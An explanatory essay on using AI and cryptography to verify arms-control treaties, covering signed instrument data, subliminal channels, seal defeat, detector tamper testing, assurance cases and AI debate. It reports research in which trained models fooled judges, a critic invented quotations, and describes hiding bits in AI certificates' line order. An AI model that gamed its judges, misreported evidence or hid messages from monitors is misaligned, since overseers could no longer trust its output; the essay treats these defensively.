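In the plutonium store, the two states drew container 463 at random. Suppose a detector measures it, an AI model assembles a certificate that the container holds the declared 0.5 kg of plutonium, and both states' checkers accept the certificate. Because neither checker inspects the container itself, their acceptance shows that the plutonium is there only if every condition in this table holds.

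| What must hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The detector measured container 463 | The host moved the label to a fuller container |
| The detector works and responded only to the container | Someone altered it or hid plutonium nearby |
| The device signed the reading before anyone could change it | Someone fed false pulses into the cable |
| The certificate uses that reading | The host substituted last year's |
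| Nobody has opened the container since | Someone emptied it overnight |
| The rule expresses what the states agreed | The drafters mistranslated a clause |
| Each checker runs as written | A chip or compiler has a hidden function |
| The secret keys are still secret and the cryptography is sound | A spy copied a key |

The declared 0.5 kg also comes from the host's own database. A host that wants to cheat needs to make only one of the eight conditions fail. If each condition independently had a 99% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 92% of the time, however rigorous the proof.

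### Seismic stations on a rival's soil

A digital signature protects a reading on its way to the checker. The instrument computes the signature from the reading with a secret key, and any later change to the reading makes the signature invalid. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on how to protect readings from instruments on an adversary's territory. In the early 1970s, Sandia was designing unattended seismic stations to be placed in the Soviet Union to monitor a proposed ban on all nuclear tests.

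Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* why the stations could not simply encrypt their data. The Soviets had to be able to read everything, or the stations might have sent out other intelligence. The Americans had to be able to tell if the Soviets changed anything. In 1972 the available ciphers used the same secret key for encrypting and decrypting, so Simmons and two colleagues devised a compromise:

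1. The station encrypts the first block of data, mixes the result into the next block, encrypts that, and continues to the end. The final value, the authenticator, depends on every bit of the data.
2. It sends the data unencrypted, with the authenticator attached. The Soviets can read the data at once.
3. The Americans have the same key, so they recompute the authenticator and compare.
4. They then give the Soviets the key. The Soviets repeat the calculation to confirm that the authenticator hid nothing, and the station moves on to a new key.

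The Soviets had to trust each transmission until its key arrived. The Americans could change keys often to shorten the wait to little more than the time of a signal's round trip by satellite.

Public-key cryptography, which became widely known a few years later, removed the wait. It uses a secret key and a public key, and nobody can practically work out the secret key from the public one. The package in the borehole would hold the secret key and destroy it if anyone tampered with the package. The Soviets would use the public key to read each message before letting it leave the country. Each message would include the station's number, the time and a running message number, so an old recording couldn't pass as a new one.

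The Americans had made the secret key, so they could forge a recording of a nuclear test, and the Soviets could dismiss a genuine one as a forgery. This would matter a great deal at the United Nations, though not if the United States only had to convince itself before leaving the treaty. Simmons solved this by chaining three or more signing units, one built by each state and at least one by a third party. Each unit adds a layer with a secret key that only its builder knows, and everyone has all the public keys. A forger would need every secret key. The host could not disown a recording by publishing its own key, because the other layers would still be secure. If all the others conspired against the Americans, the Americans would still know which recordings were genuine but could not prove it to anyone else.

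*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a further precaution in which the package generates its keys only after both sides have sealed it, so neither side can blame a forgery on an official who defected with the key.

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a cheat could only manipulate the data. If someone packed the seismometer in rubber, its recordings would be faint, but their signatures would still be valid.

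### Messages hidden in signatures

Signatures can also leak secrets. Simmons recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that in 1978 the United States considered letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. As *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the plan, a Soviet sensor in each silo would sign one bit, meaning "full" or "empty", and an American facility would forward it to Moscow. If the signature could carry ten hidden bits as well, they could identify the silo, because ten bits have 1,024 combinations.

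Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one message has a huge number of valid signatures. The sensor can try one random number after another until ten agreed bits of the signature spell out its silo's number, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The Americans would see a valid signature that looked random. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons showed that in two schemes of the time the hidden message could be as long as the open one. (Another mathematician broke one of those schemes within a week of the talk.)

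One remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes another, in which the host scrambles the exchange as it passes through. The earlier proof of knowing the factors of 8,633, which uses only remainders after division by 8,633, can illustrate the method. Suppose the sensor picks 50 because it is a code word, and sends its square, 2,500. The host picks a random number, say 3, multiplies 2,500 by 3² to get 22,500, and forwards the remainder, 5,234. When the sensor later reveals 50, the host multiplies it by 3 and forwards 150. The answer is still correct, because 150² also leaves a remainder of 5,234, but it no longer carries the code word. A sensor could still signal by answering early or late, so the host would also have to even out the timing.

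An AI-generated certificate can leak secret information through choices that don't affect its validity, such as the order of its lines. If ten lines of a refutation can appear in any order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. A host that uses a foreign-trained model to process its secret records should therefore put the lines of each certificate in a standard order before releasing it, and remove any other free choices it can find.

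### Seals, tags and enclosures

A tag identifies a container, a seal shows whether anyone has opened it, and a tamper-indicating enclosure does the same for an instrument. They provide evidence of entry but do little to prevent it, and they help only if an inspector comes back and examines them carefully.

American laboratories developed an optical fibre that wraps around a warhead and detects changes in its own length of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The seismic stations were to sit in steel tubes in concrete-filled boreholes, and their seismometers would probably detect any attempt to dig them out.

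A team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years attacking ordinary seals, including some for nuclear use, and defeated nearly all of them quickly with simple tools. An attacker can often open a seal and repair it, or replace it with a copy, without leaving signs a hurried inspector would notice. Better-trained inspectors would catch many such attacks. Johnston also proposed seals that store a secret and erase it when someone opens them, as the borehole package does with its key. An intruder would then have to recreate the erased secret, which is much harder than hiding physical damage.

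Vavrek and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a host state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords undetected. The host has the resources of a government and usually keeps the sealed equipment in its own building.

Having more people check the seals helps less than one might expect. In 2007, after a series of people had skipped or neglected their checks, the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. *Nuclear Command and Control* attributes these lapses to people relying on one another. If five people each miss a fault one time in ten, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times, provided their mistakes are independent.

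### Testing detectors for tampering

Inspectors can also look for tampering in how an instrument behaves. Vavrek and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in December 2025, adapted fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program random inputs to expose faults. Before handing over a gamma-ray detector, inspectors measure a weak caesium source 100 times, with random values for settings such as the amplification and the clock. They keep the list of settings secret. When they get the detector back, they repeat the sequence and compare each pair of readings, channel by channel:

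(before − after)² / (before + after), averaged over 1,024 energy channels.

If the readings differ only by chance, the average is about 1. In a single channel, counts of 1,000 and 1,040 give 0.8, while 1,000 and 1,100 give 4.8.

The team then tampered with its own detector. Hidden code duplicated 10% of the gamma rays whenever the clock read between 2 and 3 pm, when the inspection was due. A host could use this to hide the removal of a tenth of the plutonium from every warhead. The team set the clock at random between 1 and 4 pm, so the code ran for about a third of the readings, and 38 of the 100 crossed the alarm threshold of 2. No readings from the untampered detector did. Another attack adjusted the total count towards an expected value, and 70 of 100 readings crossed a threshold of 4. In this second test, the untampered detector gave one apparent false alarm, probably because it had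 just started up.

Each attack set off alarms, but the figures 38 and 70 mostly reflect how often the random settings triggered the attack, so they are not detection rates. A trigger that the test rarely hits is harder to find. If the code ran only during one unknown hour of the week, 100 random clock settings would have a 45% chance of including that hour. But the host gains only if the code runs during the inspection, and the inspectors know when that is.

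Inspectors may think of a new attack after the detector has left their custody, when they can no longer record a clean baseline. To address this, *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) compares a suspect detector with a different one that never left the laboratory. The team used three detectors from two manufacturers, one dating from 1985 or earlier. Normal differences between the detectors raised the average to between about 3 and 15 in most comparisons, so a fixed threshold no longer worked. When the team plotted the results against the pulse-width setting, the tampered readings were clearly above the curve formed by the others. They judged this by eye and give no detection rate. Their hidden code also duplicated half of the gamma rays, a much cruder attack than the 10% in the earlier test.

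Neither version would catch code that runs only when the detector recognises plutonium, unless inspectors tested with plutonium as well as caesium. Temperature changes can cause false alarms. The method may also be of little use with an information barrier, which displays only a few bits of output. MacArthur and colleagues suggest testing such equipment with a generator of artificial pulses, but this would test everything except the detector.

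### Stations that stopped reporting

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa missile range in northern Russia killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials linked it to a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later, the test ban organisation stopped receiving data from the stations at Dubna and Kirov, which sample the air for radioactive particles. Two more Russian stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped sending data on 13 August. The operators reported communication problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. Some of the stations later resumed transmission and began to send the missing data.

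The network's designers considered the risk of forged data. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended signing the data at every critical station, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes a working system that includes a command to replace the keys. Signing doesn't prevent a station from withholding data, and sequential message numbers show only that a message is missing, not what it contained.

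If a station signed its readings when it took them, the other members can confirm that late data are unaltered. But these stations draw air through a filter and then measure the filter, and at many of them an operator changes the filter by hand. During a gap in transmission, an operator could measure a clean filter instead, and the station would sign the result.

The gap was itself evidence, because unrelated failures would rarely cause one like it. Russia has eight such stations. If each had a 1% chance of dropping out on any given day, independently of the others, at least four would drop out in only about one in 3,000 five-day periods. A fault in a shared network could also explain the gap, so the calculation justifies demanding an explanation but does not prove concealment. Stations abroad help a little. Norway found a trace of radioactive iodine near the Russian border that August but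 could not establish its source.

A treaty could set a maximum outage and give the other side a right to inspect when several stations fail together. Brotz distinguishes between correct data and complete data. Inspectors can test a single device for correctness, but they have to judge completeness across the whole system.

### Satellite images and their provenance

In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry published satellite images to support its account of how Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine. Independent investigators compared them with commercial images of the same places and concluded that the ministry's dates were false. A forger can now also use an AI image editor to add a launcher or erase a tunnel entrance in seconds.

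Provenance standards record where a file came from. The best known, from an industry coalition called C2PA, attaches to an image a signed list of the device or program that made it and any later edits, along with a hash of the content. A small program can confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and whose key was used, but not that the scene was real. In 2025 a photographer found that one Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken if the user blended it in through the multiple-exposure function. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. A missing record proves little, since older images have none and many websites strip it out.

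Satellite images need legitimate editing, for example to correct for the camera's angle. The satellite company should therefore keep the raw data and publish a hash of every image as it arrives, before anyone knows which ones will matter. A rival's expert could then repeat the processing. A program could also check the length of shadows. With the sun 40 degrees above the horizon, for example, a 12-metre building casts a shadow of 14.3 metres. This check would not catch a forger who did the same calculation, or a plywood missile, which casts a real shadow. An image from another country's satellite is better evidence, if the two governments are not allies with the same motive.

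### Why instruments are easier to trust than a model

Certificates require trust in the eight things listed in the table instead of in the large model. Nobody can examine the model, but inspectors can duplicate, sample and dismantle instruments. If each state places its own seismometer in the same borehole, a false recording from one will not match the recording from the other.

Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a detector for the random selection that MacArthur and colleagues propose. The host succeeds in cheating if the inspectors use an altered copy and take home only unaltered ones.

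| Copies taken home | Host's best plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alter five | 28% |
| 3 | Alter two | 13% |
| 9 | Alter one | 10% |

These figures hold only if taking an altered copy apart always exposes the change. MacArthur and colleagues also warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, because inspectors have to guard the chosen copies from the moment of selection.

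Inspectors could copy a large model too, but they would learn little by taking the copy apart. A detector is also easier to test than a model, because physicists know what signal a caesium source should produce. There is no comparable reference for whether a state is complying with a treaty.

This advantage depends on keeping the instruments simple. The code that duplicated gamma rays between 2 and 3 pm had the same kind of hidden trigger that makes a rival's model untrustworthy, and it fitted easily into a detector run by an ordinary computer. If designers put a neural network inside the detector to interpret its readings, the trusted base would again include the kind of system that certificates were meant to keep out.

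## Evidence bundles for questions that need judgment

A trustworthy detector can measure the plutonium in container 463, but no instrument can show whether a laboratory serves a weapons purpose. An AI model could gather evidence on that question and submit it as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a top claim to the evidence through explicit steps. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers in safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for over fifty years to persuade regulators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements suggests that states could require an assurance case before anyone deploys an AI system.

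### Claims, reasons and doubts

Suppose a model has to support the claim that a laboratory works only on vaccines. It splits this top claim into sub-claims, for example that the equipment suits vaccine production and that the laboratory buys no more growth medium than its declared output requires. It cites evidence for each sub-claim, such as purchase records or photographs. It also has to explain its reasoning, including why the sub-claims, if all true, would be enough to support the top claim.

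A good case also records reasons for doubt, which specialists call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a former technician's statement that a locked room contains anthrax. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the laboratory's director wrote all the purchase records in the week before the inspection, they are weak evidence that the laboratory makes only vaccines, though the claim may still be true.

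Yu and colleagues mention that a real case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

### What a program can check in a bundle

A program can partly check a bundle made up of a case and its signed evidence. The program can confirm that no file has changed since its source signed it, that the dates are in a possible order and that the sums are right. It can also confirm that each quotation appears in its source and that every sub-claim has evidence, reasoning and at least one recorded doubt.

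The checking program can't tell whether the evidence supports the claim. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) stated that the available evidence "does not support a conclusion that Burma violated the NPT in 2024". A bundle could quote only "Burma violated the NPT in 2024", and a program that only searched for matching text would accept it. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this, but even the whole sentence gives an incomplete picture, because the next one expresses concern about Burma's lack of openness.

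Missing evidence is harder to detect than distorted evidence. If the laboratory had to seal a record of every delivery on arrival, a program could list the deliveries that the bundle doesn't mention, but not deliveries that nobody recorded or interviews that investigators decided not to hold.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

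ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* sets out the American case. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile over longer distances from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, then tested it from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 km. Each series of tests might have looked legal by itself, but together they would have given Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

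A bundle for this accusation would need at least four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | What a side could have made checkable | What would still need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A missile flew well over 500 km from the fixed launcher | United States: a signed radar track, from which a program computes the distance | Whether the American sensor recorded a real flight |
| That missile was a 9M729 | Russia: a record, sealed on the day, of the serial number launched | Whether the record is honest |
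| The mobile launcher fired the same missile | Russia: measurements of the tank and engine of both | Whether any remaining differences affect the range |
| Russia meant to base it on land | Russia: dated orders for launchers | What the designers intended at the time of the tests |

The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the Russian name of the launcher vehicle and the names of the companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information in order to learn how the Americans had detected the missile. A radar track would have revealed much about the detection method. A zero-knowledge proof could have shown that a sealed track was longer than 500 km without revealing the track, but other governments would still have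 had to trust the American sensor that recorded it.

In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729 missile's launch container and a diagram of its interior. TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty* gives the official range as 480 km. The United States thought the missile was longer than the older 9M728 because it had a bigger fuel tank. A Russian general replied that the tank, booster and engine were unchanged, VOA reported. Russia attributed the extra 53 cm of length to a larger warhead and a new guidance system.

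Joint measurements could have settled much of this, but only if they were precise. If range grows in proportion to fuel, about 4% more fuel would extend a missile's range from 480 km to 500 km. Inspectors would also have needed to choose the missiles at random from units in the field, since a missile prepared for an exhibition might have a smaller tank.

Russia also showed a table of launches from its Kapustin Yar test site between 2008 and 2014. It lists 117 launches, and the rows and columns add up, so a program would have found no fault with it. But the table covers only army rockets, air force and air defence missiles, and strategic missiles. It has no row for naval missiles, where a long flight from a fixed launcher might well have appeared. A rule about required parts would have caught the omission only if the drafters had thought to ask for naval tests.

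The treaty had its own forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission. It met in November 2016 without making progress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Some better evidence appeared after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes missile fragments from the Ukrainian village of Lapaiivka, over 600 km from Russian territory. Two were marked "9M729", and the missile expert Jeffrey Lewis found that the parts looked as he would expect. A military source told Reuters that one 9M729 had flown more than 1,200 km.

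A program can compute the distance from the village to the Russian border, but people have to judge whether the fragments are genuine and whether the missile came from Russia rather than Belarus, which is much closer. They also have to judge whether a missile fired in 2025 had the same range as those Russia tested before 2015. The fragments make the American accusation more believable, but Russia had six years after the treaty ended to modify the missile.

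### Standards of proof

The two governments would also have to agree on how certain a reader should be before accepting a top claim. The chemical weapons organisation's investigators use "reasonable grounds", the usual standard of international fact-finding bodies. By that standard, OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016.

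The investigators considered several scenarios, including two in which somebody staged the attack to discredit the government, for example by planting a cylinder from an earlier strike. They reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, had samples from the cylinder analysed, and consulted experts on how it could have reached the spot. The expert work included simulations of more than 40,000 trajectories. A program could repeat the simulations, but it could not decide how far to trust a witness describing events from about eight years earlier. The organisation also took custody of the cylinder only in April 2017, so its history for the first six months depends on other people's accounts.

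The investigators have authority only to establish facts. The organisation's political bodies decide whether those facts amount to a Syrian violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

American compliance reports combine the two steps. The State Department reports a "violation" when the United States has determined that a state's conduct is contrary to its obligations. If it has reason to suspect this but the facts or the law remain uncertain, it reports a "compliance concern". Neither term has a number attached, nor does "reasonable grounds" or the IAEA's broader conclusion. Some American findings appear only in secret annexes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. The State Department also judges the United States, which it found in compliance with all its obligations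 in 2024.

A treaty could set a different standard of proof for each consequence. Modest suspicion might be enough for an inspection, while sanctions would require much stronger evidence. The bundle should also keep doubts about facts separate from doubts about law, because a government can be sure how far a missile flew but unsure whether the treaty covered that flight.

### Competing hypotheses and Bayesian networks

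Intelligence agencies have long tried to make judgment more systematic. One well-known method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, uses a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each item of evidence. Analysts rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). They add up only the negative ratings and favour the explanation with the fewest points against it.

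Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, show how this can go wrong. Suppose the ratings for "the long flight was a 9M729" are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and those for "it was a naval missile" are 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Only negative ratings count, so the naval explanation wins by −1 to −2, although almost nothing supports it. Dhami et al. (2019) add that the method departs from Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others.

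Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in it and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked. All read about a fictional detainee and estimated the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics, so Bayes' rule gave a correct answer. The analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than the others.

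Simple arithmetic helped far more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. A program could easily do both steps for a bundle. But the analysts were given every probability they needed for the task, and hardly any of these are available in real disputes. Rival governments would also have to accept an average that included the other side's analysts.

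A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each claim to the evidence it would produce, with a probability for each connection. It can prevent double counting. Suppose two agencies report that the missile flew more than 500 km, and each report is eight times as likely after a long flight as after a short one. Someone who initially put the chance of a long flight at 50% and treated the reports as independent would arrive at odds of 8 × 8 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. If both agencies relied on the same radar track, the second report adds nothing, and the odds are only 8 to 1, or about 89%.

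The checker can redo this calculation, but the factor of eight is a judgment. It might come from an 80% chance that the radar shows a long track after a long flight and a 10% chance that it does so after a short one. A government that suspected the radar operators of bias might raise the 10% to 40%, which would lower the result to 67%. The two governments could at least see from the network which number they disagreed about. *Arms Control Verification Research at AWE* (Plant, 2016) lists Bayesian networks among the decision tools of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment but gives no results.

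### Cases written and reviewed by AI

In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write 70 assurance cases about whether a wildfire detection system met European cybersecurity rules. The agent searched the manufacturer's documents and cited what it found. Of the 356 items of evidence in the cases, 49 (13.8%) had no link to a source.

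A checker would find those 49 immediately. The other 307 need more work, because a link shows where an item came from, not whether it supports the claim. The researchers therefore trained another model to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right 88% of the time on an independent auditor's records, but that test used no more than 30 pairs of statements. At that accuracy, the model would misjudge about six links in a case with 50.

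The agent used a fairly small model that ran on local computers, so the best models of late 2026 would probably leave fewer gaps. But nobody in this experiment was trying to deceive the reader.

Yu and colleagues used four older models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, to review assurance cases. The reviews identified some real problems, but they also contained made-up claims and advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

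### Weak cases that look strong

A neat diagram with hundreds of valid signatures can make a poor argument look convincing. Yu and colleagues note that reviewers who have to work through a very long case may end up judging its presentation more than its argument. AI makes long, polished cases easy to produce, and *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that AI-generated cases can be hard to distinguish from human work. The American argument about Iraq's aluminium tubes would have passed the clerical checks. The checker should therefore list the items it has confirmed and the steps that people still have to judge, and should never mark a whole bundle as "accepted".

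A treaty could also require every sub-claim to come with at least one serious reason for doubt and a reply to it. AI can help find these doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2025) examines AI-generated doubts for a car's cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider, and tries to automate judging their quality, which two safety experts had done by hand in earlier work. A program can confirm that a doubt is present, but a state that wants its claims accepted will choose doubts it can easily answer.

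A state has a motive to omit evidence of its own violations that its rival doesn't share, so each side should submit its own bundle in the same format. A program could then list every item of evidence that only one side cites. For the 9M729, an American bundle might have cited naval tests at Kapustin Yar, and the comparison would have shown that the Russian bundle left them out. The comparison would still miss evidence that neither side wants to reveal, such as a radar track that exposes both an American sensor and a Russian violation.

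The two sides could also attach probabilities to their claims and score them once the truth is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A claim made with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Exaggerating confidence worsens the score on average. An analyst who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

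Scores can also reveal a consistent bias. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work in which intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious, and making the probabilities more extreme corrected much of the error. A treaty body could similarly correct a bias in a state's model after several hundred predictions that inspectors later check in person, such as whether a silo is empty.

The truth about the most serious accusations may take decades to emerge, if it ever does. A government could also have its model answer hundreds of minor questions honestly to earn an excellent score, and then lie about one important missile.

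## Rival AI systems arguing before a shared judge

If each state submits its own bundle of evidence about a disputed missile, the two states' AI models could then answer each other. The host state's model would argue that the host had complied, and the inspecting state's model would argue that the host had not. Each would point out errors in the other's case. A judge would then decide between them. The judge could be a small program, a language model or a panel of people, and experts from both states would have examined it beforehand.

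Nobody seems to have proposed having rival AI systems argue before a shared judge for a treaty. The idea applies general research on AI debate, most of which aims to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The nearest treaty proposal, *Treaty-Following AI*, describes AI agents that would refuse any instruction that breached a treaty. A shared judge would also be unusual. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms in agreements between two states, and in 58 of them the parties inspect each other without an outside body.

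### Finding one disputed addition

The exact version of the idea comes from cloud computing. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a customer with a weak computer who gives the same calculation to several powerful servers. Their method, refereed delegation, guarantees the correct answer if at least one server is honest.

Suppose two states agree on all 1,024 entries in a plutonium ledger but not on their sum. The host says 8,000 kg, and the inspecting state says 8,008 kg. The judge can settle this with a single addition:

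1. It asks both states for the running total after entry 512. Both answer 4,100, so the dispute lies in the later half.
2. It asks for the running total after entry 768. The host says 6,050 and the inspecting state 6,058, so the dispute lies between entries 513 and 768.
3. It keeps halving the range. After ten questions, the states agree that the total after entry 700 is 5,512 but disagree about the total after entry 701.
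4. Entry 701 reads 6 kg. The judge adds 6 to 5,512 and gets 5,518, which is the host's figure. The inspecting state had said 5,526, so it loses.

A liar can choose where its running totals depart from the true ones, but the addition at that point must be wrong, and the questions lead the judge to it. Doubling the number of entries adds one question, so 30 questions are enough for a billion entries. For other calculations, the parties exchange hashes of the computer's whole memory instead of running totals, and the judge repeats one step of the program. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a working prototype for Windows programs on cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), such protocols are much more efficient than proofs from a single untrusted party, and one is in commercial use among competing parties.

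The method works only under three conditions. At least one state must be honest, because if both report 8,008 kg, the judge has no dispute to examine. The states must also agree on the inputs. If their ledgers differ, the judge can compare two Merkle trees branch by branch to find the first entry that differs, as in *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022), but it can't determine which entry matches the actual plutonium. Finally, both states must be able to see the entries, because a state can't dispute a running total of figures it hasn't read. Refereed delegation therefore suits shared data, such as the test ban network's seismic recordings, better than a host's secret files.

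### Questions that need an opponent

A debate between opponents can sometimes replace a certificate that would be too long to produce or check, such as one showing that no earthquake fits a set of seismic recordings. The accuser claims that no earthquake fits, and the accused state has a fixed time to find one that does, using its model. The judge then checks only that earthquake. The same method works for the 300 silos, where the accuser loses the debate if it cannot name a forbidden arrangement that fits the data.

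The drawback is that the result now depends on the opponent's skill. If an earthquake does fit but the accused state's model fails to find it, the judge will accept a false claim. A sound checker would reject that claim however weak the other side's AI was.

Longer debates can handle harder questions. For example, the inspecting state might claim that it can plan its visits so that it will eventually see every missile, however the host moves them between visits. No fixed list of visits proves this, because each visit may depend on the host's last move. Instead, two debaters can take turns, one picking a visit and the other moving the missiles, until the judge looks at the outcome. If the claim is true, a debater who defends it perfectly always wins.

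Such questions belong to a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) showed in *AI safety via debate* that, with perfect play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE before a judge who could otherwise handle only questions in NP. They wanted to train AI systems by having them debate in front of people. In a first experiment, two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a simple program. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

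### Arguments with a flaw nobody can locate

Real debaters don't play perfectly, but the 2018 result assumed that an honest debater could carry out exponentially long calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge, and this may be extremely long.

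Debates that break a claim into smaller ones avoid writing everything out, but they are vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the host's model explains a plutonium discrepancy with 100 corrections, all of which have to be right. The inspecting state's model finds good reason to doubt that all 100 are right but can't identify an error. If it has to pick one correction to challenge, it will probably pick a sound one and lose. The host's model may be unable to find the error either.

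*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the challenger's task to estimating probabilities. The host's model, the prover, presents its 100 claims, and the inspecting state's model, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability, say 99%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails as it stands. To rescue it, the prover has to pick a claim and mark its probability as too high or too low, and the two models then debate that claim in the same way. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't do this reliably, so the estimator wins on average. The estimator needs roughly as much computing power as the prover.

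An honest host can lose too. If all 100 claims are true, the prover can raise one of them from 99% to 100%, but this hardly changes the 37%. The proof therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. An argument that needed any 90 of the 100 claims would be stable, since at 99% each it would almost certainly hold. A host would do well to take more measurements than it needs. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers who joined the project later found and fixed.)

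Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) tried to train language models to debate this way about long reading passages. The models did not learn to argue truthfully and settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame the training method more than model size. But their starting model had only about a billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about the systems a government would use.

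### Stronger debaters and weaker judges

Early experiments on debate between language models gave mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains or none when the judge could see everything. A treaty judge would often lack the host's records, which seems to favour debate, but an inspecting state's model would lack them too, whereas both debaters in the hidden-text experiments had read the text.

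*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge that sees the whole problem. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver defend its answer. Most of the gain came from better judgments of wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a treaty body could test both conditions before relying on a judge.

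These models had not been trained to win debates, and a government's model surely would be. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker Gemini model that its answers were right. Without an opponent, it learned to fool the judge. More than halfway through training, nearly all its answers included comments written to look like the judge's or a critic's. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

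The critic also learned to cheat. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge more reliable. The program that checks quotations in evidence bundles would also catch any that a critic invented.

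People can also judge debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 participants chose between two statements on little-known scientific and technical topics, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also tested AI judges.

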